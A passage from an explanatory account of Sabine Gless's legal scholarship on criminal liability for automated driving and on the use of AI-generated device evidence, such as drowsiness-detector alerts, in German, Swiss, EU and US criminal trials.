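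The manufacturer's conduct also matters if the warning was too faint or too late, or if the company had ignored reports of similar failures at other roadworks. An employee responsible for the fault could then be guilty as well as the driver, because one person's negligence does not excuse the other's. If the driver had reacted in time and the manufacturer had been careful, there would be no crime, but under German law the keeper's insurer would still have to compensate the worker.

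Cases close to the deadline are difficult to judge. In the 2016 chapter, Gless warned of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by what people learned only later. Once someone is hurt, any delay looks careless. A fixed period for taking over helps, but a driver can have both hands on the wheel within ten seconds and still not understand the situation ahead.

### The human as crumple zone

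In the subtitle of *Strafrechtliche Aspekte der Fahrautomatisierung (Beispiel Parkassistenz)* (2022), Gless asks whether the human is becoming the car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. The human would absorb the blame for a system that others designed. The chapter covers criminal responsibility for assistance systems under existing law and under possible reforms. Parking is a useful example because the driver is normally close by and able to stop the car, which makes it easy to hold them responsible. By the reasoning of her earlier work, holding the driver responsible would be fair if they saw a child behind the car and did nothing, but not if the car moved too suddenly for anyone to react.

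Gless then turned to European rules in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union – criminal liability on the road ahead?* (2023), written with Katalin Ligeti, a specialist in European criminal law. The question in the title arises because the EU sets the technical requirements that a car must meet before it goes on sale, while each member state decides whom to punish after an accident. The same fault in the same car can therefore lead to different criminal cases in different member states. The EU treaties allow common minimum rules on crimes where these are essential to enforce a harmonised policy, but the EU has not adopted any for accidents with automated cars.

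Gless has also worked on the subject at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The University of Basel lists her as a member of the AI committee of the CDPC, the Council's committee on crime problems, and includes a Council of Europe project on AI and criminal justice in her research. In 2020 the CDPC produced a feasibility study on an international instrument on AI and criminal law, with particular attention to automated driving. A different committee produced the Council's general treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 and does not settle who is criminally liable for an accident.

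### Her proposals and the law in late 2026

Legislatures have accepted much of what Gless proposed for drivers and for compensation, but less of what she proposed for operators and manufacturers.

| Proposal | Current law |
|---|---|
| Drivers may look away but must respond to a warning | German law since 2017; Swiss law, for motorways, since March 2025 |
| The keeper remains liable without fault in civil law | Germany has kept this rule |
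| Courts presume a defect if the car breaks traffic rules | A 2024 EU directive has a similar presumption for obvious malfunctions |
| Liability without fault covers software and data | The same directive covers software and some data services |
| The operator takes the driver's place | German law rejects this for highly automated cars |
| The legislature defines manufacturers' duty of care in criminal law | Germany and Switzerland still rely on general negligence rules |

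The EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on the road remain under the older rules.

German law treats whoever switches on a highly automated system as the driver, even while the car steers itself. That person must take over without delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. These duties resemble the ones Gless suggested in 2016, but they leave some of the uncertainty she wanted to remove. A driver who may legally look away can still be expected to notice other drivers sounding their horns, and courts will have to decide what else counts as obvious.

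A German law of 2021 divides the duties for driverless cars among the manufacturer, the keeper and a technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. Switzerland has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes and driverless parking in designated car parks since March 2025. The British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 comes closer to Gless's idea of an operator. It makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for that driving. That person can still be liable for failing to respond to a request to take over.

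### The first criminal cases

In 2016 the only official action against a self-driving car that Gless could cite was when police stopped a Google car for driving too slowly. Criminal cases followed in the United States. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but had not classified her correctly, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

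In a second case, in December 2019, a private driver's Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and also received probation in 2023.

In both cases the human bore the criminal consequences, as one would expect from the crumple-zone question. But both drivers had a duty to watch the road throughout, and the Uber driver was being paid to do so. By Gless's criteria they could be at fault, whatever the companies had done wrong. Neither case therefore settles how a court should treat a driver who was allowed to look away and returned to driving a few seconds too late.

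## Machines as witnesses and judges: AI in the criminal trial, 2018 to 2026

A car that may hand control back to its driver has to monitor whether the driver is fit to take over. After an accident, its records can become evidence against that driver. Such records connected Gless's work on robots with her older work on evidence. In *Artificial Justice*, a Judicature International panel discussion (2021–22), she said that questions of liability had led her to ask whether a robot could give an account of an accident, and how a court would use that account.

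Gless began with the home in *Wenn das Haus mithört* ("When the house listens in", 2018), an article on exclusionary rules in the digital age. With a voice assistant, the obvious question is whether the state may use what someone said in private. If a court admits the recording, it can listen to it and form its own view. But a car's data can also include a conclusion about the driver, and a rule on how the police may obtain the data does not help a court decide whether that conclusion is correct.

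### The drowsiness detector

Gless addressed this problem of reliability in *AI in the Courtroom* (2020). Her main example is the drowsiness detector, a safety system that EU law began to require in new cars in 2022. It combines signals such as steering, lane position, posture and eyelid movements, and can learn how a particular driver normally sits and blinks. If the signals suggest fatigue, a symbol such as a coffee cup lights up on the dashboard and the car stores the alert.

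Gless contrasted the detector with anti-lock brakes, which respond to the road and do not assess the driver. She argued that because the detector evaluates a person, courts should test its alert more like a witness's opinion than an instrument reading. She later called such material "device evidence", meaning data that a device produces under its own program without human control.

The drowsiness detector's makers did not design it for trials. A false alarm that merely causes a driver to take an unnecessary break could support a conviction for negligence if it were used in court. In *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?*, Gless, Lederer and Weigend (2024) call this use of the detector "function creep". They point out that a manufacturer may set the alarm to go off at the first sign of fatigue to reduce its own liability. A detector trained on too narrow a group of people could also mistake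 the shape of someone's eyes for sleepiness. Gless cited a study in which a system predicted sleepiness-related crashes with 96% accuracy, but the drivers were playing a computer game, so the result is weak evidence of how another system would perform on a real road at night.

She was also concerned about how courts get used to new techniques. At first they consider a technique too new to be reliable. Then they test it, begin to rely on it and may end up trusting it blindly, as happened with DNA analysis before doubts returned. In 2020 Gless placed data from consumer products at the start of this cycle, when it is easiest to set rules.

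### The driver and the deer

*When Machines Become Witnesses* (2025), the Max Planck Institute's summary of a podcast with Gless, explains that a fatigue warning system cannot recognise an animal on the road. It registers only a sudden steering movement, which it may classify as a sign of microsleep. In a hypothetical case, a driver swerves at night and injures a cyclist. The car has logged a fatigue alert, the driver says a deer ran into the road, and the manufacturer keeps the code secret.

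The alert's value as evidence depends on when it appeared. If it came ten minutes before the swerve, the deer cannot have caused it, although the driver may still have swerved because of the deer. If it came immediately afterwards, the swerve may have triggered it, and the log would then be evidence of little more than the swerve.

In the United States, each side would normally hire its own expert. Under the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert, considering among other things whether anyone has tested the method and knows its error rate. Gless saw a weakness in the standard because it applies to the expert's testimony, and the expert may do little more than pass on the machine's conclusion. She argued that the conclusion itself must meet the standard if the prosecution uses it to prove that the driver was sleepy.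 A draft federal rule published for comment in August 2025 took a similar approach to machine output offered without an expert.

The defence can cross-examine the expert but not the detector. The US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but it is unclear who the witness would be. Many people contributed to the software, and none of them could fully explain this particular alert. The defence would need the code and the training data to ask useful questions. Prosecutors must disclose important evidence in the defendant's favour, but they do not have the manufacturer's code. The defence can ask the court to order the manufacturer to produce it, but the manufacturer can invoke its trade secrets.

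In Germany, the prosecution or the court would appoint an expert, whose written report goes into a file that both sides can read before the trial. The report would state when the alert appeared and whether it grew stronger, but under the practice Gless described, it would leave out the software design and the training data. The judges could treat the report as proof that the coffee cup lit up, and as support for a finding that the driver was tired and carelessly drove on.

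The defence can ask for another expert. The court may refuse if it thinks the first report has settled the matter, unless, for example, that report contains contradictions or the new expert has better methods. But the driver may need a second expert to find the contradictions. The driver can summon one privately, but has to put up the fee.

Disputes over speed cameras have somewhat improved drivers' access to evidence. Several German courts gave drivers access to raw measurement data, and in November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a fair trial can require access to information that the authorities hold outside the case file. In the deer case, however, the manufacturer holds the information.

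Even the code might not explain the alert. It could show that a sharp turn of the wheel can set one off, which would help the driver, but not that this happened on the night in question. Gless and colleagues note that a drowsiness detector does not store everything its sensors register, and that machine learning can make it impossible to retrace how an alert came about. In principle, this uncertainty should favour the driver, since the prosecution has to prove its case. But Gless expected judges to be sceptical of a defendant who challenges a technology that normally works well.

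### Combining the two kinds of trial

Gless proposed combining the adversarial system's means of challenging the other side's evidence with the inquisitorial system's shared file and time for tests outside the courtroom. In the deer case, experts for both sides could count the alerts while a rested driver swerved repeatedly in a car of the same model, then put all the results in the file. One of the experts would then explain the results in court.

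American law would have to accept more evidence from outside the courtroom. German law would have to give the defence the same data as the court's expert, and a stronger right to challenge both the expert and the judges' view of the evidence.

Such tests would be useful even if the code remained secret, though less so for a detector that has adapted to one driver. They would be expensive for a single traffic case. Gless suggested that experts could examine a device independently of any particular case, which would spread the cost. The article describes trade secrets as one of the main obstacles for the defence but does not cover them.

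The proposal also assumes there will be a trial. Gless and colleagues describe a 2016 Swiss case in which a politician's car had repeatedly warned him of fatigue before a crash that injured a 17-year-old. He accepted a penalty order, a conviction issued by the prosecutor that becomes final unless the accused objects within ten days, so no court examined the warnings. In the United States, most defendants plead guilty, often without fully understanding how strong the machine evidence against them is.

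### Ways to challenge the car

In her later proposals, Gless tries to help the defence challenge machine evidence. *Ca(r)veat Emptor* (2022), written with the engineer Xuan Sharon Di and Emily Silverman, proposes crowdsourcing data to challenge in-car technology. If thousands of people who drive the same model shared their alerts, the driver in the deer case might be able to show, without the manufacturer's help, that evasive manoeuvres often cause false alerts. But somebody would have to collect and check the data, participants would have to share information about their driving, and people who report faults may not be typical. A high rate of false alerts could create reasonable doubt, though a low rate would not prove that the alert in this case was correct.

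The chapter "Robot Testimony?" (2024), by Silverman, Jörg Arnold and Gless, proposes a taxonomy and a standardised approach for "evaluative data", machine output that resembles an expert's opinion. For example, a steering angle is a measurement, while the finding that the driver was drowsy is an evaluation. If the evidence separated the two, the driver could accept that the wheel turned sharply and dispute only the finding of drowsiness. A common standard could also save defence experts from working out each manufacturer's system from scratch. Manufacturers would probably bear much of the cost, and no standard can recover sensor data that the car never stored.

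In their 2024 article, Gless, Weigend and Fredric Lederer, an American specialist in courtroom technology, distinguished devices that only store data, devices that also evaluate it, and devices that go on to modify their own programs. They considered the output of self-modifying devices too unreliable at present for American courts to admit. Under the ban on individually learning cars that Gless and Wohlers had proposed in 2019, courts would rarely face this kind of evidence from cars.

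For other devices, Gless and colleagues recommended that American courts adopt the German practice of having a court-appointed expert test the device before trial. The defendant could request such an expert, and both sides would have access to the findings. Because the public would pay, this would help drivers who cannot afford a private expert. Federal judges in the United States can already appoint experts, but the parties usually hire their own.

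The weak point is the expert's neutrality. In her 2020 article, Gless quoted a German reform commission's report that judges said they depended on continuing to work with trusted experts who delivered quickly. An expert who hopes for more work from the court may be reluctant to disappoint it. The 2024 article also suggests developing software that could examine an AI device from the inside, but a court would then have to establish that this software was reliable too.

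Gless, in *Rules on Expert Testimony*, a lecture of November 2024, addressed some of these difficulties. She called for standard tests of what counts as scientific knowledge about a device and where its limits lie. The defence should be able to question the expert, obtain a second opinion and have access to a model of the device. She saw the lack of such challenges as a particular problem of inquisitorial systems, and the cost of experts as one of adversarial systems, for which she suggested legal defence funds. (A different problem, an expert's own use of AI, arose in November 2026, when a Munich court suspended a white-collar trial after 21 days of hearings over an unreliable expert opinion whose faults, as Burhoff (2026), in *KI II*, reports, included a cost figure from an AI search that the expert could not trace to a source.)

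### Testing before there is a defendant

Andrea Roth, an American evidence scholar whose work on "machine testimony" Gless had used in 2020, wrote chapter 7 of the Cambridge volume that Gless co-edited. The chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), sets out four principles. Developers should test for error and bias before anyone uses a device's output in court. The defence should have access to the evidence against the accused and to technology that might clear them. The defence should also be able to contest the results, with expert help. Finally, the court should be competent to judge such evidence, and humans should remain involved in the decision.

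Roth argues that software should be tested early because it often works the same way from one case to the next, so general tests reveal more than questioning a programmer in court. In one American case, an expert found 19,500 errors in the code of a breath-alcohol device and thought nine of them could affect a reading. The court ordered changes to the program but still admitted the result, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false reading in that case. The driver in the deer case would face the same difficulty.

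Independent testers could examine code confidentially, much as the US Food and Drug Administration assesses new medicines. This could get around the problem of trade secrets, which Gless's 2020 article set aside, although the defence would have to trust the testers. Roth would also require whoever offers the evidence to show that the algorithm is fit for use as evidence, even if it comes from a commercial product. In the deer case, this would shift the burden from the driver to the prosecution. That seems fairer, since the prosecution chose to use a safety feature as evidence. Prosecutors might respond by dropping such evidence in minor cases, even when the alert was correct.

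### Device evidence across borders

In 2023 Gless reported on the cross-border admissibility of AI evidence, returning to the subject of her habilitation thesis. She had earlier asked on the Judicature International panel what happens if one country accepts "robot testimony" and another does not, and whether the second country would recognise a judgment based on such testimony.

If only the German report on the fatigue alert goes to an English court, the driver loses the German safeguards and still cannot cross-examine the detector. The French witness record in Gless's 2003 article raised the same difficulty. Device evidence is worse in one respect, because a court could try to bring the French witness to the trial, or at least have someone question them further, but it cannot question a detector that is unable to explain its alert.

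Obtaining the data has become easier. A 2023 EU regulation allows authorities in one member state to order service providers in another to hand over electronic evidence. Gless points out in *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2026) that the regulation covers all kinds of electronic evidence and does not specifically address AI.

### What European law adds

Gless takes a similar view of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. In her lecture that November, she listed it among measures that regulate technology rather than change trial procedure. The Act classifies several systems used in criminal justice as high-risk, including AI polygraphs, some profiling tools and systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight.

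If the police used such a system, these requirements could give the defence more material to examine. They would help less in the deer case, because the relevant categories depend on a system's intended purpose. A drowsiness detector is intended for road safety, and a prosecutor's use of its log does not make it a law-enforcement system.

In the 2026 chapter, Gless noted that European legislation does not specifically regulate AI as evidence and that criminal procedure remains mainly a national matter. She was still fairly hopeful that separate initiatives could develop into a strong legal framework. The European Convention on Human Rights protects privacy and the right to examine witnesses, EU data protection law requires accurate data, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty adds principles such as transparency. She expected national courts to ask the EU's Court of Justice to clarify how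 the AI Act applies.

These principles still need work before they can serve as a rule of evidence. For example, a log can accurately record the time of an alert but be wrong about the driver. In the 2025 podcast, Gless concluded that Germany would need new provisions on AI evidence.

### Could a machine be the judge?

Gless has also considered whether AI could replace the person who weighs the evidence. The title of Gless and Wohlers (2019), *Subsumtionsautomat 2.0*, refers to the old image of a judge who applies rules to facts like a machine. Most legal scholars reject that image, but Gless and Wohlers thought it was widespread among the public, partly because lawyers had done too little to explain how they reach decisions.

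They took the idea seriously for routine work such as traffic offences, where penalties often depend on a few factors, and asked what would really count against leaving such decisions to AI once it was good enough. Pre-trial detention is less suitable than it first seems. The legal conditions are few and past decisions would provide plenty of training data, but the judge has to assess the suspicion, predict the suspect's behaviour and decide whether detention is proportionate in the individual case. Judges also have to interpret open legal terms, use discretion and sometimes show mercy. Gless had already concluded in *AI in the Courtroom* that fact-finding must remain human-centred, and she returned to the case for human judges in 2023.

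American courts were already using programs to help prepare detention decisions. One of them, COMPAS, assigns defendants to risk groups according to patterns in past data. Critics found that such programs can reinforce discrimination, for example by skin colour. Since 2023 Gless has led a research group at the Max Planck Institute whose field includes this kind of profiling, "Algorithmic Profiling and Automated Decision-Making in Criminal Justice". In 2019 Gless and Wohlers warned that the complexity of a judge's work would not by itself keep machines out of it, because people might one day believe that AI imitates judicial decisions well enough.
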